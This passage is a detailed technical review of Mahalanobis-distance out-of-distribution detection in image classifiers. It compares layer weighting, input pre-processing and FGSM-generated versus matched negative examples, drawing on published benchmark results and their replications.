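Near outliers would still be hard to detect with better estimates. Even if the true covariance is known, shifting an outlier distribution by eight standard deviations along a single direction adds only 64 to an average squared distance of 2,000, and normal points already vary by about 63 around that average. A shift of 32 standard deviations adds 1,024, which is easy to detect. When Maciejewski and colleagues fitted the covariance matrix to 5,000 simulated points, they could not separate outliers shifted by 8 from normal points, but estimation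 error no longer mattered at a shift of 32.

Their results on real images also suggest that estimation is only part of the problem. With CIFAR-100 as outliers, separate covariances for each class gave an AUROC of 85.9%, compared with 78.2% for the tied matrix, although the separate matrices are much harder to estimate. On SVHN the tied matrix was better, by about two points.

### Neural collapse

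Neural collapse may explain why so few directions carry the class information. Late in training, the features of each class tend to contract towards their mean, and the class means tend to become equally far apart. The means of $C$ classes, measured from their overall average, span at most $C-1$ directions. For CIFAR-10 that is nine, the number Kamoi and Kobayashi had picked arbitrarily.

*Beyond the Class Subspace* (2026) points out that collapse concentrates nearly all the variance in these $C-1$ directions, so ordinary distance gives little weight to anything outside them. *Breaking Semantic Hegemony* (2026) makes the same argument about detectors that use the distance to the nearest training points. The Mahalanobis score avoids this problem by dividing by the variance. However, it only works if the collapse is incomplete, because if every feature vector equalled its class mean, the tied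 covariance would be zero and have no inverse.

Measurements in two papers support this picture. *MahaVar* measured how much of each feature vector's squared length lies in the subspace spanned by the class means. The average share was larger for normal images than for outliers in all 22 combinations of network and dataset with at least as many features as classes. In *MaRS*, Di Salvo, Doerrich and Ledig (2026) trained a small network to reconstruct the features of normal medical images. Its reconstruction errors were larger for outliers than for normal images, and the ratio of outlier error to normal error was 1.64 times as large in the low-variance directions as in the high-variance ones.

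The feature directions most useful for detection differ between networks. Janiak, Binkowski and Kajdanowicz (2025), in *A Geometry-Based View of Mahalanobis OOD Detection*, removed the highest- or lowest-variance directions in a range of modern networks. One transformer did best with mainly its low-variance directions. Some networks needed only a few high-variance directions, and others needed most of their directions.

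*A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier, 2025) reports the opposite of Kamoi and Kobayashi's result. On convolutional networks, which include ResNets, discarding the low-variance directions improved the Mahalanobis score in 50 of 64 comparisons. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier suggest that those directions held mostly irrelevant variation. They also found that measures of neural collapse correlate with which detectors work best on a network. The two results may therefore differ because the networks had collapsed to different degrees, but nobody has shown this.

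The claim that class information is unnecessary is also too strong. On ImageNet, *MahaVar* raised the average AUROC of the original score from 80.2% to 86.8% by adding the variance of the distances across classes. *CORE* (2026) found that even the part of the feature vector outside the main subspace points towards a class-specific average more for normal images than for outliers. The effect was several times stronger in transformers than in convolutional networks.

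Neural collapse is also an incomplete explanation, because it describes where training images end up in feature space but does not imply that unfamiliar images will end up elsewhere. Kamoi and Kobayashi found cases where the low-variance directions did not help. They tested networks trained to compare images by distance instead of with a softmax layer, using characters from one alphabet collection as normal inputs and characters from another dataset as outliers. On one such network, the marginal Mahalanobis score had an AUROC of 57.5%, compared with 72.4% for ordinary distance. On a softmax classifier with the same architecture, the marginal score did better, with 80.7% compared with 47.5% for ordinary distance.

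## Why does the full method need a second detector trained on negative examples?

The plain Mahalanobis score can detect an outlier only if its features look unusual at the one layer the score uses. The full method of Lee and colleagues scores an input at several layers and takes a weighted sum of the scores. It also alters the input slightly before scoring it, much as ODIN does. The best weights and alteration size depend on what the outliers look like, so normal images alone can't determine them. The second detector, a logistic regression, therefore learns the weights from both normal inputs and negative examples, which are abnormal inputs.

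### Scoring every block

ResNets and DenseNets consist of blocks of layers, and the method takes features from the end of every block. Each block outputs a stack of grids called channels, and each channel measures how strongly some pattern appears at each position in the image. The method averages each channel over all positions, so a block with 64 channels yields 64 features.

Lee and colleagues give computational efficiency as the reason for averaging. A reviewer asked whether the need to estimate a covariance matrix was another reason, and for early blocks it would be. A block with 64 channels of 32 × 32 values produces 65,536 numbers per image. Their covariance matrix would have about 2.1 billion distinct entries and no inverse, because CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training images. Averaging avoids this but discards information about where in the image a pattern appears.

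Each block gets its own class means and tied covariance, which the method estimates from the training images as before. Let $d_{\ell,c}^2(x)$ be the squared Mahalanobis distance from image $x$ to class $c$ at block $\ell$. To score a new image, the method goes through the blocks and does the following at each one:

1. It finds the nearest class, $\hat c$.
2. It moves every pixel by a fixed amount $\varepsilon$ in the direction that brings the features closer to that class:

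$$\hat x_\ell = x - \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x\, d_{\ell,\hat c}^2(x)\big)$$

3. It computes the Mahalanobis score of the altered image:

$$M_\ell = \max_c\big(-d_{\ell,c}^2(\hat x_\ell)\big)$$

The final score is a weighted sum over the blocks:

$$S(x) = \sum_\ell \alpha_\ell M_\ell$$

The method alters the original image separately for each block, and the nearest class can differ from block to block. For each block, it computes a gradient and then runs the altered image through the network, so it is slower than the plain score, which needs a single pass.

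### What the alteration does

Lee and colleagues call step 2 input pre-processing and describe the change as noise, although it isn't random. For a small $\varepsilon$, it raises the score by approximately $\varepsilon$ times the sum of the absolute values of the gradient:

$$M(\hat x) \approx M(x) + \varepsilon \sum_i \left|\frac{\partial M}{\partial x_i}\right|$$

An image therefore gains more if its score is more sensitive to changes in the pixels. Suppose a normal image scores −560 and an outlier scores −540, so the outlier looks more normal. If the gradient sum is 60,000 for the normal image and 20,000 for the outlier, a step of 0.001 adds 60 to the normal image's score and 20 to the outlier's. The scores become −500 and −520, and the normal image now ranks higher.

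Anthony and Kamnitsas (2023), in *On the use of Mahalanobis distance for out-of-distribution detection with neural networks*, describe the underlying pattern as an empirical finding: the distance usually changes faster for normal images than for outliers. The algebra doesn't guarantee it. If $J$ is the matrix of derivatives of the features with respect to the pixels, the gradient of the squared distance is

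$$\nabla_x\, d_c^2 = 2J^\top\Sigma^{-1}(f-\mu_c)$$

If $J$ were the same for every image, an outlier twice as far from the mean as a normal image, in the same direction, would have twice the gradient, and its score would rise more. The alteration can help only if the features of normal images respond to pixel changes strongly enough to outweigh this effect.

Some outliers may not fit the pattern. In the example, an outlier with a score of −600 and a gradient sum of 130,000 would rise to −470, overtaking the normal image it had correctly ranked below. The benefit can also be small. When Anthony and Kamnitsas applied the alteration at the last hidden layer of a ResNet, with chest X-rays showing pacemakers as outliers, AUROC rose only from 57.1% to 57.4%, even though they used outliers to choose the best $\varepsilon$.

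### The best layer depends on the outlier

Lee and colleagues measured AUROC separately for each block of a DenseNet trained on CIFAR-10. Features from earlier blocks often worked better than the final ones, for example on LSUN, TinyImageNet and DeepFool images. This is plausible because the last layers specialise in telling the training classes apart, while earlier ones retain more information about simple patterns such as texture.

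Anthony and Kamnitsas ran a more controlled test. They trained a ResNet to distinguish X-rays of enlarged hearts from X-rays of collapsed lungs, then made outliers by adding a grey square or a white ring to normal test images. The network and underlying images were the same for both shapes. Detection of the squares was better in early layers and poor at the last hidden layer, while detection of the rings peaked at a different depth. Optimising the layer weights for one shape made detection of the other worse.

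They found a similar pattern with real outliers, using ResNets trained to recognise fluid around the lungs:

| Outliers | AUROC, last hidden layer | AUROC, best layer | Position of the best layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| X-rays with pacemakers | 57.1% | 75.1% | After operation 51 |
| X-rays of women, when the training data showed only men | 55.6% | 72.2% | After operation 44 |

This comparison is less controlled than the one with added shapes, because the two rows use networks trained on different data. The best-layer figures are also upper bounds, because Anthony and Kamnitsas used the outliers themselves to pick each layer. Even so, a detector that used only the last hidden layer would do little better than guessing in either case.

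A single set of weights can at best be a compromise between different kinds of outlier. Anthony and Kamnitsas also tested one ResNet on detecting both pacemakers and women's X-rays. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of normal images accepted and the share of outliers rejected. Optimised weights reached 68.1%, barely more than the 67.6% for an equally weighted sum that left out the last hidden layer. Four detectors at different depths reached 71.4% when an image counted as an outlier if any of them rejected it. But their thresholds were chosen by a search that used the outliers, so 71.4% is also an upper bound.

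The learned weights also change with the outliers used to fit them. *Unified Multi-Layer Subspace Modeling for Cross-Domain OOD Detection* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026) fitted weights for the four main blocks of a ResNet, using one outlier dataset at a time. Early blocks got the most weight in a task with microscope images of tissue, middle blocks in one with surgical video, and late blocks on ImageNet. Even within ImageNet, two sets of near outliers led to different weights.

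In benchmarks by Krumpl and colleagues, the layer-weighting detector had an average AUROC of 98.4% on three medical tasks, the highest of all the methods tested. On ImageNet it had 54.4%, while the plain score had 89.8%. The group proposes a competing method that doesn't learn layer weights, so they have an interest in showing this weakness. Still, the gap on ImageNet is too large to ignore. Adding more layers and a trained regression made detection far worse there than using one layer.

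### Why normal images cannot set the weights

The logistic regression takes the scores from all blocks and estimates the probability that an image is normal:

$$P(\text{normal}\mid x) = \frac{1}{1+\exp\!\big(-b-\sum_\ell \alpha_\ell M_\ell\big)}$$

Fitting the regression means choosing the offset $b$ and the weights $\alpha_\ell$ that give the training examples' correct labels the highest possible probability. If every example is normal, raising $b$ pushes all the probabilities towards 1 whatever the weights are, so the data provide no basis for weighting one block more than another. With negative examples, raising $b$ makes the errors on those examples worse, so a good fit requires weights that separate the two groups.

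Picking the best step size $\varepsilon$ also requires abnormal images for comparison. Lee and colleagues chose $\varepsilon$ from 11 values between 0 and 0.2. Normal images alone show how much their own scores rise at each value, but not whether the scores of outliers rise more or less.

Normal images are enough to put the blocks' scores on a common scale. For Gaussian features, the standard deviation of the squared distance is the square root of twice the number of features, which is about 11 for a block with 64 features and 32 for one with 512. Summing the raw scores therefore gives the larger block almost three times as much influence. Anthony and Kamnitsas avoid this in their separate detectors by standardizing each layer's score with the mean and standard deviation of its training scores. This corrects for scale but doesn't show which layers will respond to an outlier.

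Some users therefore avoid learning the weights. *Natural Attribute-based Shift Detection* (2021), for example, uses the penultimate layer alone or a uniform sum over all layers, because finding the optimal combination requires outlier data. The pytorch-ood library gives every layer a weight of 1 unless the user sets other values by hand (*Source code for pytorch_ood.detector.mmahalanobis*).

### Two sources of negative examples

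Lee and colleagues obtained negative examples in two ways. In one, matched tuning, they took 1,000 images from the same outlier dataset they later used for testing, but kept them separate from the test images. They used cross-validation, fitting the regression on some of the 1,000 images and checking it on others. With a CIFAR-10 classifier and SVHN as the outlier set, the regression learned from real house numbers which blocks detect house numbers best.

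They repeated the tuning for every combination of classifier and outlier set, as Liang and colleagues had done for ODIN. Two network types, three training datasets and three outlier sets per training dataset make 18 combinations, each with its own weights and step size.

The other source of negative examples was FGSM, an adversarial attack. Attacked versions of normal images served as negatives, and the originals served as positives. This requires no outlier dataset, and a user can do it before the classifier receives any outliers. The drawback is that FGSM images, unlike natural outliers, still belong to the known classes, so the two kinds of image may affect different blocks of the network.

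FGSM also requires someone to choose the strength of the attack, and Techapanurak, Suganuma and Okatani (2019), in *Hyperparameter-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Softmax of Scaled Cosine Similarity*, object that Lee and colleagues don't discuss how to do so. The attack strength determines how abnormal the negative examples are. It is separate from the $\varepsilon$ in the scoring steps, which determines how far the detector alters every image it scores.

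The strength of the adversarial images varies widely between papers, and there is no standard value. In their tests on detecting attacks, Lee and colleagues used FGSM images with an average pixel change of 0.21 for DenseNets and 0.25 for ResNets. *Tracking the Discriminative Axis* (2026) fits the layer weights with FGSM images of strength 0.001. The two works may scale pixel values differently, so these numbers aren't directly comparable.

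### An example with two layers

A small example shows how much the choice of negatives can matter. Suppose a network has two layers whose scores on normal images are independent and Gaussian, each with mean 0 and variance 1. FGSM lowers only the first layer's mean score, by 4, while a natural outlier lowers only the second layer's score, by 3.

For two Gaussian groups with the same covariance $\Sigma$, the best weights are $\alpha = \Sigma^{-1}\delta$, where $\delta$ is the drop in average score from the normal group to the negative one. This follows from the derivation that links Gaussian classes to softmax. Logistic regression approaches these weights as the number of examples grows. Here $\Sigma$ is the identity matrix, so the weights equal $\delta$.

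If a detector with weights $\alpha$ meets an abnormal input with shift $\delta'$, its AUROC is

$$\text{AUROC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\alpha^\top\delta'}{\sqrt{2\,\alpha^\top\Sigma\,\alpha}}\right)$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable is below $z$. The results are:

| Source of the weights | Weights | AUROC on FGSM images | AUROC on the outlier | Outliers caught at the 95% threshold |
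|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM images | $(4,0)$ | 99.8% | 50.0% | 5% |
| None (equal weights) | $(1,1)$ | 97.7% | 93.3% | 68% |
| The natural outlier | $(0,3)$ | 50.0% | 98.3% | 91% |

The detector trained on FGSM images detects them nearly perfectly but does no better than guessing on the outlier. Weighting the layers equally works well on both, although whichever layer doesn't respond adds some irrelevant variation. Matched tuning gives the best result on the outlier, but the resulting detector misses FGSM images.

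Lee and colleagues see an advantage in giving ineffective layers weights close to zero. This helps if the negative examples resemble the outliers the detector will later encounter. In the example, FGSM doesn't affect the second layer, so the regression gives it a weight of zero and discards the only layer that can detect the outlier. *No True State-of-the-Art?* concludes that the weights "cannot be properly chosen" when the outliers are unknown, and uses a single layer instead.

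The strength of the attack can change the weights too. Suppose a weak FGSM attack lowered both scores by 1, and a strong one lowered the first by 10 and the second by 2. The weak attack would give equal weights and an AUROC of 93.3% on the outlier. The strong attack would give weights of $(10,2)$ and an AUROC of 66%, although its images are easier to tell apart from normal ones. Good performance on the negatives is therefore a poor guide to the right attack strength.

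Scores from real layers are probably correlated, because each block computes its features from the previous block's output, and this correlation can make the mismatch worse. With a correlation of 0.5 between the two scores, the original FGSM shift of $(4,0)$ would give weights of about $(5.3,-2.7)$. The second weight is negative because the regression subtracts the second score to cancel variation that the layers share. An outlier that lowers only the second score then looks more normal than a typical normal image, and the AUROC falls to 11%. Equal weights would still give an AUROC of 89%.

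Real outliers and attacks probably affect several layers at once, so the mismatch should usually be smaller than in these examples. If the outlier lowered the first score by 1 and the second by 3, the FGSM weights would reach 76% with independent layers.

### How much the two additions gain

Lee and colleagues tested the additions separately and together, on a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10 with SVHN as the outlier set:

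| Input pre-processing | Layer weighting | TNR at 95% TPR |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | 54.51% |
| Yes | No | 92.26% |
| No | Yes | 91.45% |
| Yes | Yes | 96.42% |

The plain score misses 45.5% of the house numbers. Either addition alone reduces this to less than 9%, and both together reduce it to 3.6%. Their gains overlap heavily because each catches most of the outliers the plain score misses.

However, every row except the first uses an $\varepsilon$, a set of weights or both that Lee and colleagues tuned on SVHN images. The table therefore measures the combined benefit of the additions and of tuning on the outlier set. It can't show how much of the 42-point gain would remain on an outlier set that wasn't used for tuning.

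It is also unclear how much the Mahalanobis distance itself contributes to the full method. Another reviewer of Lee and colleagues' paper asked whether the results came from the distance, the hidden features, the combination of layers or the logistic regression. Testing ordinary distance with the same layers and regression could help answer this, but the published comparison doesn't include that test. After reading the reply, the reviewer still wanted more controlled experiments on the separate components, especially because the improvement over earlier methods was so large.

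### The objection to known outliers

The reviewer who asked about averaging also objected to matched tuning. The reviewer wrote that if the developer knows what the outliers look like, detection is "just a typical toy problem of two class classification". The reviewer acknowledged that earlier work used the same procedure, but wanted every evaluation to assume that the outliers or the attack were unknown.

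The comparison with ordinary classification is partly unfair, because the regression has only one weight per block and an offset. It can't learn in any detail what a house number looks like, as a classifier trained on the images could. But it can learn at what depth house numbers stand out, and the two-layer example shows that this alone can make the difference between a good detector and a useless one.

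Lee and colleagues answer the objection with a test that uses FGSM images as negatives, which was already in their paper when the reviewer read it. The reviewer called the results "pretty interesting", asked for them to be more prominent, and remarked that performance fell only a little. In the published version, performance for the CIFAR-10 ResNet falls considerably on one outlier set, SVHN, where the full method catches 75.8% of images with FGSM negatives instead of 96.4%.

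## Does training the second detector on adversarial examples improve out-of-distribution detection?

Whether training on adversarial examples helps depends on what the detector is compared with. In the 2018 experiments of Lee and colleagues, a layer-weighting detector trained on FGSM images caught fewer outliers than one tuned on the same kind of outliers used in the test, but more than the maximum softmax probability, which needs no negative examples. For someone without outliers to train on, the most important comparison is with the plain Mahalanobis score, which also needs no negative examples. Few experiments have tested this, and their results conflict.

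### Eighteen pairs from 2018

Lee and colleagues ran the full method on all 18 pairs of classifier and outlier set, once with each kind of negative example. The table gives the percentage of outliers detected at the 95% threshold, with two softmax-based scores for comparison.

| Network and training data | Outliers | Maximum softmax probability | ODIN, matched tuning | Full method, FGSM negatives | Full method, matched tuning |
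|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet, CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 40.2 | 86.2 | 89.6 | 90.8 |
| | TinyImageNet | 58.9 | 92.4 | 94.9 | 95.0 |
| | LSUN | 66.6 | 96.2 | 97.2 | 97.2 |
| DenseNet, CIFAR-100 | SVHN | 26.7 | 70.6 | 62.2 | 82.5 |
| | TinyImageNet | 17.6 | 42.6 | 87.2 | 86.6 |
| | LSUN | 16.7 | 41.2 | 91.4 | 91.4 |
| DenseNet, SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 69.3 | 71.7 | 97.5 | 96.8 |
| | TinyImageNet | 79.8 | 84.1 | 99.9 | 99.9 |
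| | LSUN | 77.1 | 81.1 | 100 | 100 |
| ResNet, CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 32.5 | 86.6 | 75.8 | 96.4 |
| | TinyImageNet | 44.7 | 72.5 | 95.5 | 97.1 |
| | LSUN | 45.4 | 73.8 | 98.1 | 98.9 |
| ResNet, CIFAR-100 | SVHN | 20.3 | 62.7 | 41.9 | 91.9 |
| | TinyImageNet | 20.4 | 49.2 | 70.3 | 90.9 |
| | LSUN | 18.8 | 45.6 | 56.6 | 90.9 |
| ResNet, SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 78.3 | 79.8 | 94.1 | 98.4 |
| | TinyImageNet | 79.0 | 82.1 | 99.2 | 99.9 |
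| | LSUN | 74.3 | 77.3 | 99.9 | 99.9 |
| Mean | | 48.1 | 72.0 | 86.2 | 94.7 |

These scores are dated because the networks are small by current standards, and resizing artifacts may make the shrunken TinyImageNet and LSUN images easier to detect. The last two columns are still worth comparing because the two versions differ only in the negative examples and the settings fitted to them.

Training on FGSM images instead of real outliers lowers the mean share of outliers detected from 94.7% to 86.2%. Five of the 18 pairs account for about 95% of the total loss, each dropping by between 20 and 50 points. The other 13 change by less than five points, and two of those improve slightly.

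Three of the five involve the ResNet trained on CIFAR-100. The share of SVHN images the detector catches falls from 91.9% to 41.9%, TinyImageNet from 90.9% to 70.3%, and LSUN from 90.9% to 56.6%. With the DenseNet trained on the same data, the share falls by 20 percentage points on SVHN but does not fall on the other two, so the drop depends on the network as well as on the datasets.

A user could not have predicted this from results on FGSM images. In a separate experiment on detecting attacks, the detector for the same CIFAR-100 ResNet separated FGSM images from normal ones with an AUROC of 99.8%.

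### Compared with softmax-based scores

With FGSM negatives, the full method caught more outliers than the maximum softmax probability in all 18 pairs. When both methods were tuned only on FGSM images, it also beat ODIN in all 18, and ODIN's mean was 60.9%. So someone choosing between these methods in 2018 without real outliers had good reason to prefer the Mahalanobis detector. But we can't attribute the advantage to adversarial training examples alone, because the method also uses the Mahalanobis distance, features from several layers and a different way of altering the input.

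Lee and colleagues describe their method as consistently better than both rivals under FGSM tuning, but it sometimes did worse than the maximum softmax probability on area under the precision-recall curve. This measure summarizes what share of the accepted images are normal as the threshold changes. For the CIFAR-100 ResNet with TinyImageNet as outliers, the FGSM-trained detector scored 76.8% and the maximum softmax probability scored 79.7%. With LSUN as outliers, the scores were 70.3% and 77.6%. Precision falls most when outliers rank at the top, so the detector probably scored some outliers higher than most normal images.

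The paper also claims that the method with FGSM negatives outperforms ODIN even when ODIN is tuned on real outliers. That would be impressive, since ODIN then has information that the Mahalanobis detector lacks. It holds for the mean, 86.2% against 72.0%, and for 15 of the 18 pairs. It fails for three, all with SVHN as the outliers:

| Classifier | ODIN, tuned on SVHN | Full method, FGSM negatives |
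|---|---|---|
| DenseNet, CIFAR-100 | 70.6% | 62.2% |
| ResNet, CIFAR-10 | 86.6% | 75.8% |
| ResNet, CIFAR-100 | 62.7% | 41.9% |

Comparing AUROC gives a fourth exception. For the CIFAR-100 ResNet with LSUN, ODIN has an AUROC of 85.6% and the FGSM-trained detector 82.3%, even though the FGSM-trained detector catches more outliers at the 95% threshold. It scores more of the LSUN images below the threshold, but it must rank the rest higher than ODIN does.

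### Compared with the plain Mahalanobis score

Lee and colleagues plot results for the plain score on a few of the 18 pairs but give exact figures for only one, the CIFAR-10 ResNet with SVHN as outliers:

| Detector | TNR at 95% TPR | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Plain score, last hidden layer | 54.5% | 93.9% |
| Full method, FGSM negatives | 75.8% | 95.5% |
| Full method, matched tuning | 96.4% | 99.1% |

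For this pair, FGSM training achieves about half the improvement that matched tuning does at the 95% threshold. The AUROC gain is much smaller, at 1.6 points. One pair is not enough to answer the general question, and this one may not be typical, since it is among the five where FGSM negatives did much worse than real outliers.

Two later papers reran the FGSM-trained detector on the same pair and got opposite results. *Deep Residual Flow for Out of Distribution Detection* (Zisselman and Tamar, 2020) used it as a baseline, where it caught 87.5% of the house numbers with an AUROC of 97.4%, better than the original result. Kamoi and Kobayashi got an AUROC of 67.5%, more than 26 points below the 93.9% they measured for the plain score. On the only pair for which all these figures exist, FGSM training either helps or does serious harm, depending on who ran the experiment.

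Zisselman and Tamar also report a result that allows a partial comparison on a second pair, CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet. The Mahalanobis score from only the first of the layers they extracted from the CIFAR-100 ResNet detected TinyImageNet images with an AUROC of 97.0%, with no regression to combine layers. In their test of the full method, the FGSM-trained detector reached 76.9% and the one with matched tuning reached 98.2%. The features therefore contained enough information to detect these images, but the weights learned from FGSM images didn't make good use of it. This doesn't show that an untrained detector would have done better in practice, because a user without outliers wouldn't know to pick the first layer.

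In *Entropic Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Macêdo, Ren and colleagues (2019) test a different method that needs no tuning. They train the classifier with a modified loss based on the distance from an input's features to a learned prototype of each class, then score inputs by the entropy of the output probabilities, which measures how evenly the probability is spread over the classes. They compare their results with the 2018 paper's published FGSM-tuned figures because they regard FGSM tuning as a more realistic test than matched tuning.

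The FGSM-trained Mahalanobis detector had the higher AUROC in 13 of the 18 pairs. The method without tuning had the higher AUROC in the other five, including all three for the CIFAR-100 ResNet, where it scored 93.2% on LSUN and the FGSM-trained detector scored 82.3%. The two methods used different classifiers, and the modified loss requires training a new one, so the results compare complete systems. They still suggest that the FGSM-trained detector was weak on the CIFAR-100 ResNet. Macêdo and colleagues also point out that altering each input before scoring it takes time, about 15 milliseconds per image on a graphics processor for the CIFAR-10 ResNet. Their own method classified and scored an image in about 4 milliseconds.

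### Matched results replicate, FGSM results do not

The disagreement over one pair is part of a wider pattern. The next table compares the AUROC from three papers' runs of the full method on the two CIFAR ResNets. With matched tuning, their figures are the same to one decimal place, so the matched-tuning column has one number per row.

| Classifier and outliers | Matched, all three papers | FGSM, Lee and colleagues | FGSM, Zisselman and Tamar | FGSM, Kamoi and Kobayashi |
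|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, SVHN | 99.1% | 95.5% | 97.4% | 67.5% |
| CIFAR-10, TinyImageNet | 99.5% | 99.0% | 97.9% | 94.9% |
| CIFAR-10, LSUN | 99.7% | 99.5% | 99.2% | 98.0% |
| CIFAR-100, SVHN | 98.4% | 84.4% | 93.2% | 93.2% |
| CIFAR-100, TinyImageNet | 98.2% | 87.9% | 76.9% | 76.3% |
| CIFAR-100, LSUN | 98.2% | 82.3% | 66.2% | 65.4% |

The agreement under matched tuning suggests that the original paper and both reruns used the same trained networks, which Lee and colleagues had released. The FGSM results, however, differ by up to 30 points, and the order of difficulty changes too. For the CIFAR-100 ResNet, the detector caught the smallest share of outliers on SVHN in the original paper, but SVHN was the easiest of the three sets in both reruns. It is therefore unsafe to conclude from the 2018 table that detectors trained on FGSM examples are especially bad at detecting house numbers.

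None of the papers explains the differences. The strength of the attack may have varied, or FGSM images may be too easy to detect. If their scores are far below those of normal images at every layer, a regression could separate the two groups using any layer or mixture of layers, and small differences in the sample or the software's settings could determine the weights. The choice of weights wouldn't matter for FGSM images, but it could matter a great deal for an outlier that only some layers detect. Real outliers are harder to separate from normal images, so training on them would constrain the weights more tightly. This would explain why the matched results are so stable, but nobody has tested it.

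Averaging over all 18 pairs hides some of this instability. In Zisselman and Tamar's rerun, the mean share of outliers caught fell from 94.0% with matched tuning to 83.8% with FGSM negatives, a slightly larger drop than in 2018. In Kamoi and Kobayashi's rerun, the mean AUROC fell from 98.9% to 92.8%, compared with 98.9% to 95.9% in the original.

Gomes, Alberge and colleagues (2022), in *Igeood*, ran a wider test, with a benchmark of nine outlier datasets that included textures, printed characters and random noise. The same six combinations of network and training data gave these means for the Mahalanobis detector:

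| Classifier | TNR, matched tuning | TNR, FGSM negatives |
|---|---|---|
| DenseNet, CIFAR-10 | 76.6% | 75.9% |
| DenseNet, CIFAR-100 | 67.2% | 60.4% |
| DenseNet, SVHN | 93.3% | 93.7% |
| ResNet, CIFAR-10 | 82.5% | 78.6% |
| ResNet, CIFAR-100 | 70.4% | 57.4% |
| ResNet, SVHN | 96.8% | 96.3% |
| Mean | 81.1% | 77.0% |

The average loss is 4.1 points, about half the 2018 loss, and again comes mainly from the CIFAR-100 classifiers. But matched tuning also does much worse here than it did on the original outlier sets. The wider benchmark includes near outliers, such as CIFAR-100 images for a CIFAR-10 classifier, and when no layer detects an outlier well, good weights do little better than bad ones. The smaller gap is therefore not clear evidence that FGSM images are better substitutes than they seemed. Results also varied widely between outlier sets, with a standard deviation of 36 points around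 a mean of 57.4% for the CIFAR-100 ResNet with FGSM negatives.

Gomes and colleagues propose a detector based on another distance. Its performance drops more than the Mahalanobis detector's when FGSM images replace real outliers, falling from 92.9% to 79.5%. The version with real outliers also estimates the outliers' average features and variances, which the FGSM version doesn't use. These estimates capture more from matched data than a handful of layer weights can, so performance drops more without that data.

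### Adding ODIN to the regression

Kamoi and Kobayashi also tried FGSM negatives with their combination of ODIN and the Mahalanobis score, in which the regression takes ODIN's score as an extra input. Under matched tuning, adding ODIN to the original Mahalanobis detector never reduced the AUROC by more than 0.1 points. With FGSM negatives, adding ODIN raised the AUROC in five of the 18 pairs, lowered it in six and left it unchanged in seven.

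Some of the changes were large. ODIN raised the AUROC from 89.5% to 94.6% for the CIFAR-100 DenseNet with SVHN as outliers, but lowered it from 98.7% to 89.4% for the SVHN DenseNet with CIFAR-10 as outliers. The worst case was again the CIFAR-10 ResNet with SVHN as outliers, where the AUROC fell from 67.5% to 38.2%. An AUROC below 50% means the detector tends to rank SVHN's house numbers as more normal than CIFAR-10 images.

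Kamoi and Kobayashi find it understandable that ODIN can hurt, because its score comes from the softmax output, which adversarial attacks manipulate. A negative weight on that score could produce a reversed ranking. FGSM can make a classifier assign a wrong label with high confidence. If the attacked images had higher ODIN scores than normal ones, the regression would learn to treat a high score as a sign of an abnormal input. House numbers, which tend to have low ODIN scores, would then look normal. This mechanism is a guess, but it fits the result, and a detector trained on real house numbers would not make this mistake.

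### When the weights should transfer

The two-layer example in the previous section showed that weights learned from one kind of abnormal input can be useless for another. The same simplified model gives a general rule. Let $\delta$ be the average drop in the layers' scores caused by FGSM, $\delta'$ the average drop for an outlier, and $\Sigma$ the covariance of the scores, which the model assumes is the same for all groups. The weights learned from FGSM images are $\Sigma^{-1}\delta$, and putting them into the earlier formula for AUROC gives

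$$\text{AUROC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{D'\cos\theta}{\sqrt2}\right)$$

with

$$D' = \sqrt{\delta'^\top\Sigma^{-1}\delta'}, \qquad \cos\theta = \frac{\delta^\top\Sigma^{-1}\delta'}{\sqrt{\delta^\top\Sigma^{-1}\delta}\;D'}$$

$D'$ measures how far the outlier's scores are from normal when the detector uses the best possible weights. The cosine measures how similar FGSM's pattern of score changes across layers is to the outlier's. It is 1 if both lower the layers' scores in the same proportions, 0 if the patterns are unrelated, and negative if the weights move the outlier's combined score in the wrong direction. Matched tuning gives a cosine of 1.

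Transfer should therefore work when the attack and the outlier disturb the same layers, or when the outlier is so easy to detect that even poorly chosen weights are good enough. For example, a cosine of 0.5 reduces the AUROC from 97.7% with matched tuning to 84.1%, but if matched tuning gives 99.997%, the AUROC only falls to 97.7%.

The formula also gives a rough estimate of how poor the match was in the worst cases. For the CIFAR-100 ResNet with LSUN, the drop from 98.2% to 82.3% in the 2018 paper corresponds to a cosine of about 0.44. The 65.4% that Kamoi and Kobayashi found corresponds to about 0.19. These values assume Gaussian scores and ignore any difference in how much the detectors altered their inputs.

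Some direct evidence suggests that attacks and outliers affect features in similar ways. Kamoi and Kobayashi found that, in the last hidden layer of the CIFAR-10 ResNet, the features of both FGSM images and house-number images varied more than those of normal images, even in directions where normal features hardly vary. This similarity should help a detector trained on FGSM images to detect house numbers, but their FGSM-trained detector had an AUROC of only 67.5% on the same network and outliers. Similar behaviour at one layer is evidently not enough, because the regression also has to weight that layer against the others.

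The second situation may explain the classifiers trained on SVHN. In the 2018 table, FGSM negatives lowered their scores by at most 4.3 points on any outlier set. Photographs of animals and scenery differ from house numbers in almost every respect, so most layers probably detect them and the exact weights matter little. This is a conjecture, because Lee and colleagues published layer-by-layer results only for a network trained on CIFAR-10.

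The best evidence that training on adversarial examples can fail is the single-layer result on TinyImageNet, where one layer of the CIFAR-100 ResNet did far better alone than the FGSM-trained combination of layers. The regression must have given that layer too little weight or let other layers cancel it out. Telling which would require comparing the weights learned from FGSM images with those learned from real outliers, and Lee and colleagues report neither set.

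The training procedure may contribute as well. Kamoi and Kobayashi also trained their FGSM-trained detectors on normal images with added random noise, labeled as normal. This teaches the detector not to mistake harmless noise for an attack. It could also reduce the weight of layers that respond to any unusual pixel pattern, and some of those layers may be good at detecting outliers.

Layer weights are not the only setting that has to transfer. FGSM images also determine how much the detector alters each input before scoring it, and Zisselman and Tamar provide evidence that this choice can go wrong. Their method replaces the Gaussian model with a trainable one that starts out Gaussian and then adapts to the actual shape of the features. They tested it with and without the alteration, on the CIFAR-100 DenseNet with SVHN as outliers:

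| Tuning | TNR without alteration | TNR with alteration |
|---|---|---|
| Matched | 73.0% | 84.9% |
| FGSM negatives | 59.8% | 48.9% |

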